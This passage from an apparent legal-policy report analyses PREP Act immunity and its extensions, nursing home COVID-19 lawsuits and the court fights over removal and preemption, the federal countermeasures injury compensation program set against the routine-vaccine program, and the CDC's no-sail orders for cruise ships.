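This is a sensible result for a worker who has to ration a scarce product, since any choice would leave someone unprotected. The reasoning is harder to extend to a facility that forgot to order masks, because nobody else received the masks its residents lacked. In its fifth opinion, in January 2021, HHS considered claims that facilities had failed to provide protective equipment. It distinguished neglect from "conscious decision-making" about whether to use a product, and said the Act covered only the latter,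 according to Mondaq's *Advisory Opinion Clarifies Expansive PREP Act Preemption*. In its sixth opinion, HHS said that providers did not have to follow the federal priority list for vaccines to keep their immunity.

### Immunity after the emergency

The Section 319 emergency was due to end on May 11, 2023. Immunity for products connected to a federal agreement could continue, but many other uses would lose protection unless another emergency declaration applied. HHS announced a plan to prevent this loss on April 14 and issued the eleventh amendment on May 9. Becerra found in the amendment that COVID-19 still presented a "credible risk" of a future emergency, and the Act allows a declaration on that basis.

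The amendment extended immunity through 2024 for licensed COVID-19 vaccines, tests, and products with emergency authorization, whether or not an emergency was in effect. Becerra also wanted people injured by the vaccines to remain eligible for the federal compensation program. He kept the pharmacy rules for flu vaccines because flu and COVID-19 together could overwhelm hospitals. The override of state law for routine childhood vaccines generally ended with the emergency.

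In December 2024 Becerra extended these protections through December 31, 2029. He cited continuing outbreaks and the need to develop and stockpile vaccines and treatments. Manufacturers keep their immunity for another 12 months after that date to dispose of remaining products.

The extension was still in place in July 2026, after HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had signed documents terminating the related declarations that allow emergency use of COVID-19 drugs and devices. He found that the circumstances behind them "no longer exist" (quoted in Mealey's *HHS*, 2026). The device declaration is due to end on December 26, 2026, and the drug and vaccine declaration on June 29, 2027. *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that PREP Act immunity continued.

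*HHS Secretary Kennedy terminates EUA authorization declarations for certain drugs*, a post on the legal blog The Vaccine Court, explains that immunity and emergency authorization come from different statutes. A vaccine with full FDA approval can therefore remain covered by immunity until the end of 2029. A product with only emergency authorization may lose immunity for later uses if that authorization ends and nothing replaces it.

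### Speed and state control

The best argument for amendment by notice is that it let HHS add vaccinators quickly. In early 2021, one notice cleared legal obstacles in every state at once. Otherwise, dozens of legislatures or licensing boards would have had to act, each on its own schedule.

According to HHS, most Americans who received COVID-19 vaccines and tests got them from a pharmacy, and in 2022 nearly 90 percent of Americans lived within five miles of one. But these figures do not show how many vaccinations depended on the amendments. Florida already allowed pharmacists to give adults certain vaccines. And 19 states had adopted the testing policy by late April 2020, which suggests that some states could move quickly on their own.

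Critics object that one official rewrote state professional law. The overrides covered a short list of products and kept many state rules, so Malone exaggerates in *The PREP Act* when arguing that states "effectively lost control over regulating medical practice within their own borders." But the overrides lasted a long time, and a state that wants to stop pharmacy technicians from giving flu vaccines may have to wait until 2030. The Act also bars the state from challenging the Secretary's decision in court.

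The override's usefulness also depends on federal advice, because pharmacists must follow the recommendations of the CDC and its vaccine advisory committee when giving COVID-19 vaccines. When Arizona was preparing for its autumn 2026 vaccinations, the committee had not met since 2025, according to *No prescription needed for new COVID-19 shots in Arizona*. Arizona law requires pharmacists to follow the committee's recommendations unless a public health authority issues a standing prescription. State officials issued one so that residents could get the vaccine without seeing a doctor first.

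The need for speed justifies the early amendments much better than the later ones. HHS announced the eleventh amendment almost four weeks before it took effect, and then had 19 months before the next expiry date. It had time to ask states and the public for comments before extending the overrides for another five years. Congress could allow immediate amendments during the first months of an emergency and require public comment, or a vote, before HHS extends them.

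## Lawsuits over COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes

Nursing homes argued that PREP Act immunity covered them even for products their staff had failed to use. Relatives of residents who had died of COVID-19 sued in state courts, typically alleging that workers had gone without masks, missed symptoms or failed to keep sick people apart. The homes moved the cases to federal court, where judges nearly always sent them back. In June 2022, in *Anita Martin v. Petersen Health Operations*, Judge Easterbrook (2022) reported the parties' count of more than 80 other suits that had been moved and sent back, though that count does not show how many families won.

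The homes raised separate questions about which court should hear the case and whether they were immune. A home could lose on the first and still win on the second, because state judges must also apply the PREP Act. Even lawyers sometimes failed to distinguish the two. Nixon Peabody's *SCOTUS rejects nursing home PREP Act immunity case* (2022) uses "immunity case" for an appeal about which court should hear a family's claims. The Supreme Court's refusal to take that appeal left the home's immunity undecided.

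### Why the choice of court mattered

A defendant can generally move a case to federal court, or "remove" it, only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. A plaintiff can file in federal court when the claim arises under federal law or, in some cases, when the parties come from different states. A federal defense is not enough, so if a New Jersey family sues a New Jersey nursing home for negligence, the claim arises under state law even if the home plans to use the PREP Act as a defense.

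The homes therefore argued that the families' claims had been federal from the start. If they had succeeded, many families would have lost their lawsuits, because the Act allows suits only for willful misconduct and ordinary neglect does not meet that standard. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law center at Harvard, warned that the homes' theory would be an "unprecedented expansion of preemption," reaching well beyond injuries from vaccines or defective equipment.

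Removal also delayed cases. Ricardo Saldana died in a California nursing home in April 2020, and his family sued in June. The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until November 2022.

Ordinarily, a defendant cannot appeal an order that sends a case back to state court. But a defendant that says it acted under a federal officer can appeal, and the appeals court may then review all of its other arguments. Nursing homes therefore had good reason to include this claim even when it was weak. In *Laura Hudak v. Elmcroft of Sagamore Hills* (Moore, 2023), the facility asserted the claim when it removed the case to federal court but did not develop the argument, and it still got a full appeal.

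### Complete preemption

Preemption is ordinarily a defense that a state court can consider. Under the rare doctrine of complete preemption, a federal statute occupies a field so fully that judges treat a state-law claim as federal, and the defendant can remove it to federal court. The Supreme Court has recognized only three such statutes, which concern labor contracts, employee benefit plans and the interest that national banks charge.

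The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, was the first appeals court to consider the nursing homes' argument. Joseph Maglioli and three other residents of two homes there had died of COVID-19. Their estates alleged, among other failures, that the homes had let visitors and employees in without masks or temperature checks. In *Estate of Joseph Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings, LLC* (2021), Judge Porter found that the PREP Act creates an exclusive federal claim for willful misconduct, but that the estates could not have brought it. They alleged negligence, and nothing in their complaints suggested that the homes had meant to achieve a wrongful purpose. Porter wrote that there is "no COVID-19 exception to federalism" and concluded that the cases belonged in state court.

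The homes also argued that because the Act's compensation fund was the exclusive remedy for everyone else, it should make negligence claims federal too. The Third Circuit answered that applying to a fund is not a lawsuit, and that no appeals court had ever found complete preemption on that basis. It contrasted the PREP Act with the law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. That law also set up a fund, but it separately created a federal claim for damages from the attacks in general, which was broad enough to absorb state negligence suits.

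Other appeals courts agreed that negligence claims like these should stay in state court. The Fifth Circuit called the earlier rulings "sound and persuasive" in *Mitchell v. Advanced HCS, LLC* (2022). The Second Circuit ruled the same way in a case against a hospital, *Solomon v. St. Joseph Hosp* (2023). The American Health Law Association's *Second Circuit Says COVID-19 Negligence Action Against Hospital Belongs in State Court* (2023) reports that the court joined every other federal appeals court to have ruled on the issue.

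The appeals courts differed over claims of willful misconduct. The Saldanas had brought one under California law, alongside claims for elder abuse, neglect and wrongful death. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Saldana v. Glenhaven Healthcare*, Judge Schreier (2022) accepted that the PREP Act might preempt the willful misconduct claim but held that the Act was not a complete preemption statute. The nursing home, Glenhaven (2022), told the Supreme Court that this conflicted with the Third Circuit's reasoning. The Court declined to hear the case, leaving the disagreement unresolved. 600 Camp's *PREP not completely PRE-emptive* (2022), a legal blog post, quotes how the Fifth Circuit avoided the question.

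| Date | Court and case | Does the Act completely preempt willful misconduct claims? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Third Circuit, *Maglioli* | Suggested that it does | Third Circuit |
| February 2022 | Ninth Circuit, *Saldana* | Suggested that it does not | Schreier |
| March 2022 | Fifth Circuit, *Mitchell* | Assumed that it does, without deciding | 600 Camp |
| June 2022 | Seventh Circuit, *Martin* | Did not decide | Easterbrook |
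| January 2023 | Sixth Circuit, *Hudak* | Expressly left the question open | Moore |
| April 2023 | Second Circuit, *Rivera-Zayas* | Held that it does | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |

The difference matters when a family accuses a home of deliberate wrongdoing. In New York, the home could probably move the claim to federal court if it met the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct, and the family would then face the Act's strict rules. In California, the family has a better chance of staying in state court, although the home could still use the Act as a defense there.

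Nursing homes kept trying to move these lawsuits to federal court. In April 2024, Judge Hardiman sent another one, *April Carroll v. Comprehensive Healthcare Management Services LLC* (Hardiman 2024), back to a Pennsylvania court. It concerned a man who had cleaned and done laundry at a nursing home. *Maglioli* had already settled the legal point.

### Did nursing homes act for the federal government?

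The federal-officer removal statute is meant to keep hostile states from trying federal officials in state court for doing their jobs. It also covers private parties "acting under" those officials. Glenhaven argued that the federal government had compelled nursing homes to help fight COVID-19 by directing how they tested residents, used protective equipment and did nearly everything else.

The documents did not support this. Schreier found that the agencies had used the memoranda to make recommendations and tell homes what they "should" do. Even binding rules would not have helped Glenhaven much, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a cigarette maker did not act under federal officers merely by obeying detailed federal regulations. To act under them, a company has to help carry out the government's own work. Moore gives the example of a firm that the Federal Aviation Administration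 hired to remove mold. The agency controlled the workers' hours and could dismiss them.

The homes also pointed out that a federal agency had listed their workers as part of the country's critical infrastructure. The Third Circuit noted that the same list included clergy, plumbers and dry cleaners, and Congress had plainly not made all of them federal agents.

Their third argument was that the lawsuits depended on an important federal issue, as HHS had asserted in the fourth amendment to its declaration. But a family can state a negligence claim without mentioning the PREP Act. Easterbrook expected the main disputes in Anita Martin's case to be about facts, such as whether the home had let sick employees work.

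### How judges treated HHS's opinions

The homes' best support came from HHS, whose general counsel asserted in January 2021 that the PREP Act completely preempts state-law claims related to COVID-19. HHS repeated the point in an amendment published on February 2. Eight days later, a federal judge in California sided with the defense in *Garcia v. Welltower OpCo Group LLC* and kept the case instead of sending it back to state court. When the Third Circuit surveyed the trial court rulings, it cited 20 as sending cases back and only *Garcia* as keeping one. Another judge in the same district had sent the Saldanas' case back, and the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind both judges, later agreed with him.

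The appeals courts gave HHS's view almost no weight. At the time, judges often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. But the Third Circuit held that Congress had given HHS no authority to decide how far federal courts' power extends. It also found nothing persuasive in HHS's amendments, which did not analyze the statute's text.

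The nursing home in *Martin* went further and argued that the general counsel's opinions had the force of law, because the Act bars courts from reviewing the Secretary's actions under the section that governs declarations. Easterbrook replied that the general counsel is not the Secretary, that the opinions were not issued under that section, and that a judge who interprets the Act in a private lawsuit is not reviewing an official's letter. The opinion on preemption itself disclaimed any legal force. Easterbrook also called the general counsel's reasoning "thin" and noted that the United States had not filed a brief in any court to explain it.

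Under these rulings, writing its lawyers' opinions into the declaration did not let HHS decide which court hears a family's lawsuit. HHS could still use the declaration to choose which products and people the Act protects.

### When staff do not use a countermeasure

William Koballa lived with his wife in an assisted-living facility in Ohio. According to his daughter Laura Hudak's complaint, he fell ill on May 4, 2020, soon after the facility stopped family visits. An employee emailed Hudak the next day that a nurse and a doctor had examined him and that the doctor suspected allergies, but neither had seen him. By May 9 he could not walk or feed himself. The medics who took him to the hospital noticed that the employees were not wearing masks. He tested positive for COVID-19 and died several days later.

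The PREP Act gives immunity from claims for losses "relating to" the administration or use of a countermeasure, and masks can be countermeasures. The Act protects a nursing home sued over a failure to use masks only if that failure counts as "relating to" their use.

The Act's text gives the homes some support. "Relating to" is a broad phrase. The Act also defines willful misconduct as "an act or omission," so Congress evidently expected some claims to concern failures to act. HHS's reasoning about rationed vaccine could also apply to masks. If a home gives all 50 of its masks to staff on its COVID-19 ward, a resident infected on another ward could blame that decision.

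But an omission can also occur while someone is using a product, as when a pharmacist gives a vaccine without checking for allergies, so the word does not show that Congress meant to cover complete non-use. Other parts of the Act suggest that it did not. Moore notes that a willful misconduct complaint must describe conduct relating to a countermeasure "administered to or used by the person" for whom the suit is brought. Hudak did not claim that any product her father received had harmed him. Easterbrook wrote that an allegation that a home failed to use masks is "the opposite" of a claim that a countermeasure caused harm.

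Elmcroft, which ran Koballa's facility, relied instead on the declaration's broad definition of "administration," arguing that it had been managing a location. Moore replied that the definition covers only locations used for distributing and dispensing countermeasures, so handing out medicine does not make a care home immune for everything that happens in the building.

The families' reading of the Act is better for cases of ordinary neglect. The Act is supposed to encourage people to use these products, but immunity for complete non-use would protect a home that left its masks in a cupboard as much as one that handed them out. Families would also get nothing, because the compensation fund pays only for injuries directly caused by a countermeasure. The case of the 50 masks is harder because the home did use its supply. Moore left open whether non-use could ever qualify, as the Fifth Circuit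 had in 2022.

Many allegations against nursing homes do not involve a product. Marlene Hill, Martin's mother, died in an Illinois home in May 2020. Martin alleged that the home had too few nurses, let some of them work while sick and failed to isolate residents with symptoms. Easterbrook thought none of this related to a covered countermeasure. Immunity might or might not cover allegations about testing. If a home relied on a false negative result and moved an infected resident into a shared room, the loss would have some connection to the use of a test. If it never tested the resident, the family could argue that immunity did not apply because no test was used. A single lawsuit may contain several of these allegations, so a home could be immune from part of it.

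The appeals courts did not rule on immunity. They discussed non-use of countermeasures in deciding whether the families had a federal claim, and the Third Circuit expressly left ordinary preemption to the state courts. The state rulings on school vaccination clinics do not settle whether immunity covers non-use, because workers there had given the children a vaccine. Those rulings do show that state judges will enforce the Act against sympathetic plaintiffs when a countermeasure was used.

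### State immunity laws

By November 2021, a majority of states had also given nursing homes some form of immunity, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. These state laws could matter more than the PREP Act in a neglect case, because a state can grant immunity for health care in general, without tying it to a product as the PREP Act does.

New York's Emergency or Disaster Treatment Protection Act, passed early in the pandemic, is an example. Zachary Solomon entered a hospital there with COVID-19 in March 2020, spent ten days on a ventilator and developed severe pressure sores. He alleged that staff had failed to turn him, change him and care for his skin. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the hospital invoked both the PREP Act and the New York law. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but the Second Circuit held that it belonged in state court, where the hospital could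 raise both defenses again.

New York repealed its law in 2021, a year after the first wave of deaths. The repeal ended the protection for later care, but it could help families whose relatives had died in 2020 only if it applied retroactively. Homes can fairly object to retroactive repeal because they treated patients under the law as it then stood, but families also have a fair argument that careless homes should not keep a protection the legislature came to regret.

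Supporters of these laws argue that homes were short of staff, tests and equipment through no fault of their own. Ordinary negligence law already allows for this to some extent, because courts compare what a home did with what a reasonable home would have done in the same circumstances. A home sued for not providing masks can defend itself by showing that it could not buy them. It would still have to pay lawyers to make that argument, and a jury might judge decisions made in April 2020 by what doctors learned later.

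It is hard to tell whether immunity made care worse. The PREP Act probably had little effect on how homes used masks in the first months, because managers could not have known whether it covered a failure to use them. HHS did not amend its declaration to address non-use until December 2020. State laws offered clearer protection, so any effect is more likely to appear there. A useful study would compare homes in states with and without immunity and adjust for differences in staffing, supplies and the timing of outbreaks.

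Nursing homes also had less informal oversight than usual. Visiting relatives often notice when a resident is not eating or has not been washed, but in spring 2020 many could not get in. Hudak and her sister learned how ill their father was only when they saw him in person. The threat of a lawsuit was one of the few outside pressures left on homes in those months, and state immunity laws weakened that threat.

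## Compensation for people injured by pandemic countermeasures

The PREP Act bars most lawsuits over covered products. Injured people can instead seek compensation from a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency within HHS, runs the program with money from Congress. By June 2026, people had filed more than 14,000 claims over COVID-19 products and HRSA had paid 60, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

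### Making a claim

The imaginary patient whose pharmacist overlooked her allergy in November 2021 could not sue him for negligence, but she could apply to the program, which would not require her to show that he was careless. This is an advantage over a lawsuit, especially for people who react badly to a vaccine that was made and given correctly.

She would have had to apply by November 2022. The deadline is one year after a person receives or uses the product, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* (December 2024), so a late diagnosis does not extend it. A letter of intent is enough to meet the deadline, and applicants can send their medical records later.

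Her injury must also be serious, which generally means that it warranted hospital care or caused a significant loss of function or disability, such as permanent brain damage. A week sick in bed would not qualify.

Next, she must prove that the vaccine directly caused the injury, using "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence." Falling ill soon after the injection is not enough by itself. For pandemic flu and smallpox products, HRSA has tables of injuries that it presumes a product caused if symptoms began within a set period. A person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome within that period after an H1N1 flu vaccine therefore starts with a presumption in their favor. COVID-19 products have no table yet, according to HRSA's *CICP Fact Sheet*, so those claimants must prove causation themselves.

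The woman must make sure that HRSA receives her medical records, including records from the year before the vaccination if they are needed to show her earlier health. HRSA will not contact her doctors or pay for the records. In Sweden, claimants can authorize the compensation program to obtain their records, and an official there told GAO that this speeds up decisions.

If a claim succeeds, the program can pay for medical costs and part of the claimant's lost income, but not for pain and suffering or legal fees. The Defender's *COVID Vaccine Injury Program Paid for One Death in March* puts the limit on lost-income payments at $50,000 a year. Survivors can receive a death benefit, which was $370,376 for a death in 2021.

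The program is also the "payer of last resort," in HRSA's words, so it covers only what insurers and other programs do not. If the woman's health insurer paid all but $4,000 of her hospital bill, the program could pay the $4,000 and part of her lost wages.

If HRSA rejects a claim, the claimant has 60 days to request reconsideration and cannot submit new documents with the request. A panel from outside the program reviews the file, and a senior HRSA official makes the final decision, which the claimant cannot appeal to a court. By July 2024 the panels had reviewed 392 requests and reversed three decisions, and those three claimants won only a medical review of their claims.

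### Claims, denials and payments

*Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, a Malone News article by a prominent critic of the program, reports HRSA's figures for September 1, 2026. They are consistent with those HRSA published for June.

| COVID-19 claims | June 1, 2026 (HRSA) | September 1, 2026 (Malone News) |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 | 14,206 |
| Decided | 7,407 | 8,122 |
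| Found eligible | 109 | 120 |
| Paid | 60 | 63 |
| Denied because medical records were missing | 2,944 | 3,387 |
| Denied because the claim was late | 2,633 | 2,711 |
| Denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,457 | 1,640 |
| Denied because the program did not cover the product, or the claim named none | 264 | 264 |

By September, HRSA had found about 1.5 percent of the decided claims eligible. The article's figure of 0.78 percent is the share HRSA had paid. Nearly 80 percent of the denials were for missing records, late filing or a product the program didn't cover, so HRSA never decided whether a countermeasure had injured those people. About 7 percent of the claims it decided on medical grounds succeeded.

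The 63 payments totaled about $7.55 million, including a single payment of $5.9 million for a rare clotting disorder. The median was $4,918.75. Of the first 30 payments, 25 were for heart inflammation and 27 were below $10,000 (HRSA, 2025). Two of the largest of those 30 were $2.56 million for the clotting disorder and $370,376 for a case of heart inflammation, the latter exactly equal to the death benefit. Rohde (2026), in *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP*, counted three death benefits for COVID-19 vaccines by June 2026.

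The typical payment looks very small for an injury serious enough to need hospital care, most likely because insurers had already paid most of the bills. By June 2026, four people whom HRSA had found eligible had received nothing because they reported no expenses that the program could cover. The published figures do not include how much income or health any claimant lost, so they are not enough to judge whether the payments were adequate.

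### Four staff and more than 10,000 new claims

The program received 491 claims in its first decade. Most came soon after the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, and between fiscal years 2013 and 2019 it never received more than 11 in a year. It had four staff when COVID-19 arrived. People then filed 4,721 claims in fiscal year 2021 and 6,156 in fiscal year 2022.

Until September 2021, claimants could apply only by mail. Staff spent 20 to 30 minutes typing each claim into a computer system, and they tracked medical reviews outside it. HRSA officials also told GAO that they had little research for deciding whether such new products had caused an injury.

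The program also had no money for a surge in claims. According to a presentation by HRSA (2025), it received its first direct appropriation, $5 million, in fiscal year 2022 and $7 million in each of the next two years. HRSA used the money to hire 32 people in 2022. It decided 91 claims in fiscal year 2022, 1,177 in fiscal year 2023, and 1,924 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2024.

GAO found that a decision on the medical evidence took 24 months on average. HRSA took an average of 14 months to reject a claim at the first check, where staff look at matters such as the filing date. Those times include waiting for claimants to send documents. In OpenTheBooks' *Comment from CICP spokeswoman*, a spokeswoman for the program said that about 90 percent of claims were awaiting medical records and called this the main cause of delay. But HRSA leaves sick people to collect those records from several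 doctors at their own expense, so its own rules cause part of the delay.

HRSA has since reduced the backlog of undecided claims for all products, from 10,341 in June 2024 to 6,756 in June 2026. At that pace, it would need nearly four more years to finish. However, 57 percent of its decisions in those two years were denials for missing records. Some of those claimants may have given up on weak claims, and others may have been too ill to complete the paperwork.

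HRSA signed an agreement in 2022 that lets it bring in contract medical reviewers quickly, but only when it has money to pay them. Sweden had such contracts before the pandemic. A Swedish official told GAO that the country's program handled the extra claims without changing its average decision time.

### The older program for routine vaccines

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 for injuries from routine childhood vaccines, such as the measles vaccine. HRSA helps run the program, but claimants file a petition in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, where judicial officers called special masters decide who receives money. *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (Hickey and Rogers, 2025) describes the program's appeals, its payments and claimants' right to sue afterwards.

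| Feature | Countermeasures program | Routine-vaccine program |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Appropriations from Congress | Excise tax on each covered vaccine |
| Usual deadline for an injury | One year after use of the product | Three years after the first symptom |
| Who decides | HRSA | Special masters |
| Appeal | Reconsideration by HRSA | Two federal courts |
| Lawyers' fees | Not paid | Reasonable fees paid |
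| Pain and suffering | Not paid | Up to $250,000 |
| Death benefit | $370,376 for a death in 2021 | $250,000 |
| Lawsuit afterwards | Only for willful misconduct | Allowed, with limits on claims against manufacturers |
| Share of decided claims that succeeded | About 1.5 percent for COVID-19 | About 50 percent since 1988 |

The routine-vaccine program is more generous on almost every point except the death benefit. By August 2026 it had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, and it had paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026).

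The gap between the two success rates overstates how differently the programs treat similar injuries. The older program's figure includes settlements, as well as cases that HHS conceded or a special master upheld. Doctors have also had decades to study the side effects of routine vaccines.

Still, paying for lawyers probably explains part of the gap. Most rejected COVID-19 claimants lost because of paperwork or deadlines, and a lawyer can collect records, track the deadline and advise people with hopeless claims not to file. The tax also gives the older program steadier funding. HRSA officials told GAO that similar funding would let the countermeasures program hire staff in proportion to its caseload.

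### Attempts to change the system

The routine-vaccine program still did not cover COVID-19 vaccines in May 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The HHS Secretary must add a vaccine to that program's injury table within two years after the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. Jeanne Materese sued HHS in February 2026, accusing Secretary Kennedy of breaking this rule. HHS has answered that the countermeasures program is an adequate alternative (The Defender). Even if Materese wins, the routine-vaccine program could not cover COVID-19 vaccine injuries until Congress taxed the vaccines, because it covers only vaccines subject to the tax.

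Two other women sued HRSA in December 2025 after it denied their claims. They argue that its eligibility rules are so restrictive that they violate the Constitution. Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy helped found and which publishes The Defender, is supporting their case. No court appears to have ruled on it yet.

Erica Samp reported severe illness after two COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021 and applied for compensation within the one-year limit. HRSA denied her claim in 2024 because it found too little evidence that the vaccine was the cause. An injury table for COVID-19 might have given her a presumption that the vaccine caused her illness, but HHS had not issued one. In May 2026 she asked a federal court to make HHS do so. The court has paused the case while HHS works on a table.

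Under the PREP Act, the Secretary "shall" establish an injury table, which supports Samp's argument. HRSA began work on one in February 2022 and planned to publish a proposal in November 2024. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that HHS now expected to propose the table in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027. The program already covers COVID-19 products, so the table would mainly make some injuries easier to prove.

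An injury table could also reopen the program to some people who missed the deadline. Flores, who represents the two women in the constitutional case, notes in *The HHS Secretary is Required to Publish a Covered Countermeasure Injury Table* that people who become eligible because of a new table have one year from its creation to file. This may help even people whom HRSA had already rejected as late, if their injuries appear on the table, although Malone News argues that a table would do nothing for them.

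Representative Paul Gosar's End the Vaccine Carveout Act, introduced in September 2024, went further than moving claims to the older program. It would have removed COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act and let injured people sue manufacturers. Kennedy endorsed the bill before he became Secretary. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Kennedy has so far left the immunity in place.

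### Whether the program can replace a lawsuit

Defenders of the program can argue that it pays few people because few were seriously injured. In KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez put the rate of heart inflammation in young men who received mRNA vaccines at about 1 in 20,000, and the rate of blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine at about 1 in 500,000. Many claims may also concern illnesses that followed a dose only by coincidence. A court would also require proof of causation, and a low rate of successful claims does not by itself make a program unfair.

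But the success rate doesn't measure how many claimants were injured, because HRSA rejected most claims before examining the cause of the injury. The 7 percent rate among claims decided on medical grounds is better evidence for the defenders. Even so, HRSA applied a demanding standard of proof to new products, often with little research available, and no judge could check its conclusions.

The one-year deadline is too short given how slowly that research appears. In September 2022, HRSA asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review possible harms from COVID-19 vaccines. Their report came out in April 2024, but people vaccinated in spring 2021 had to file by spring 2022. Someone who already suspected the vaccine could protect a claim with a letter of intent, but someone diagnosed 14 months after vaccination could not. Canada and Singapore allow three years,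 and Sweden allows ten.

Lawsuits against drug companies also take years, so the program's slowness is easier to defend than its procedural rules. The risk of paying for coincidental illnesses justifies a strict test of causation, but not the one-year filing limit, the ban on new documents at reconsideration or the lack of court appeals, because none of these helps HRSA tell a real injury from a coincidence. Congress could change all three without exposing manufacturers to lawsuits, since the government pays the claims.

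## The order that stopped cruise ships

None of the federal declarations described so far allows an official to close a private business. The CDC relied on an older law for that power, Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, and on March 14, 2020 it ordered cruise ships in U.S. waters to stop operating. The first ship to carry paying passengers again under CDC rules sailed more than 15 months later, on June 26, 2021.

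### A quarantine power from 1944

Section 361 allows the HHS Secretary to make and enforce regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. For enforcement, it lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, followed by "other measures." (The power to bar people at the border is in a separate section.)

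Section 361 does not depend on a Section 319 declaration, but the quarantine regulations have their own requirements. The CDC Director can detain an arriving ship if there is reason to believe it is or may be infected. The Director can also act to stop disease from spreading between states after finding state and local measures inadequate. Another regulation lets the Director set health conditions that a ship must meet before it enters port and lands passengers, an old maritime practice called "controlled free pratique." Violating the quarantine rules is a crime, and the Coast Guard must help enforce them.

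CDC had rarely issued no-sail orders before, and had aimed them at particular ships where inspectors found problems. Misrahi (2023), in *All Hands on Deck*, dates the last one before the pandemic to 2001. (Misrahi is a senior HHS lawyer who works on CDC matters, and his account leans toward the agency.)

### Two outbreaks and a 30-day stop

In February 2020, more than 700 people aboard the *Diamond Princess* in Japan caught the virus within three weeks of the first identified case. In March, after an outbreak on the *Grand Princess*, about 2,000 passengers disembarked in California and went into federal quarantine or isolation. Their median age was 66.

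These quarantines took a lot of work. CDC had to give each person a written order within 72 hours and reassess it within another 72, while federal agencies arranged food, laundry, prescriptions and counseling. Local officials in Costa Mesa, California, obtained a court order that kept *Diamond Princess* passengers out of a vacant state building. CDC concluded that it could not keep quarantining passengers from one ship after another.

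On March 13, the Cruise Lines International Association, the main trade group, announced that its members would stop sailing from U.S. ports for 30 days. The next day, CDC issued its *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020), which applied to passenger ships that could carry at least 250 people on overnight trips. The order exempted any ship whose operator suspended sailing voluntarily, so at first it bound only the minority of lines that had not already stopped.

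A ship under the order could not take on passengers or let anyone ashore without federal approval. Its operator also needed Coast Guard approval to start or continue operations, including changing berths, anchoring and discharging waste. In port, the operator had to follow CDC's health instructions, hand over passenger lists and logs, and collect specimens for testing. The ship could still take on supplies and move when safety required it.

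CDC extended the order three times. The April extension, *Modification and Extension of No Sail Order and Other Measures* (2020), would have ended early if the Section 319 emergency had expired. The *Second Modification and Extension of No Sail Order and Other Measures* (2020) ran to September 30, and the *Third Modification and Extension of No Sail Order and Other Measures* (2020) ran to October 31. The trade group had extended its own suspension before each of the last two extensions, and by August its members had agreed not to sail before the end of October.

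### Why the ships stopped so quickly

More than 250,000 passengers left over 120 ships during the first suspension. CDC could achieve this partly because it had few companies to deal with. By the end of April 2020, seven operators, which ran about 95 percent of the ships under the order, had submitted the health plans that CDC now required.

Ships are also hard to hide, so the Coast Guard could tell whether a company was complying without inspecting its records. A cruise is worth little if passengers cannot board or land. Operators could also withdraw their ships from U.S. waters. Windstar did, and Carnival told CDC in May that it had none left there.

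It is hard to tell how much the order added, because the industry had suspended cruises on its own. Companies had strong reasons to stop after two notorious outbreaks, and a line that kept sailing might not have found a foreign port that would accept its ships. The order's main effect in March was probably to stop the remaining lines from taking customers from those that had suspended.

Cruise lines complied less well with rules when CDC could not observe compliance from shore. In July, CDC described allegations that some lines had held social gatherings for crew, kept crew bars and gyms open, and moved crew between ships without permission. It sent formal notices to Holland America, Norwegian and Disney. Most of the health plans also needed several rounds of revision.

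### The crews left aboard

In April 2020, after the cruises had stopped, about 95 ships with nearly 80,000 crew aboard were still off the U.S. coasts and in the Bahamas. CDC also knew of 20 ships in U.S. ports or at anchor with known or suspected infections among the crew, according to Groups Today's *CDC Announces Modifications and Extension of No Sail Order* (2020). Some crew had to stay to keep the ships safe, and they lived in close quarters where the virus spread easily. Several became so ill that they had to be evacuated at sea.

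Sending the rest home was slow. CDC did not want infected workers on commercial flights, so a company had to arrange private transport, screen each person for illness and provide masks. A company official also had to certify compliance and faced criminal penalties for a false statement. By July 10, CDC had helped about 8,825 crew members return home, or 11 percent of the April total, though others may have left after their ships sailed to foreign ports.

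CDC had good reason to be cautious, since a single ship's crew could carry the virus to dozens of countries. But its precautions left workers confined for months on ships where they could catch it. Between March 1 and September 28, CDC counted 3,689 COVID-19 cases and 41 deaths on cruise ships, and the virus had reached more than 82 percent of the ships under U.S. jurisdiction. The March order allowed crew to leave only under federal direction, and CDC did not require detailed plans for their care until a month later.

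### Four steps back to sea

On October 30, 2020, CDC replaced the ban with CDC's *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements*, usually called the Conditional Sailing Order. It let companies restart in four phases:

1. Test the whole crew and install equipment for testing people on board.
2. Run a simulated voyage with consenting participants, after making agreements with ports, hospitals and providers of quarantine housing.
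3. Apply to CDC for a sailing certificate.
4. Carry paying passengers under continuing restrictions, and cancel a voyage if cases passed a set threshold.

CDC decided against keeping the ban because a ban would treat careful and careless companies alike. A company that prepared well was supposed to be able to restart before its competitors.

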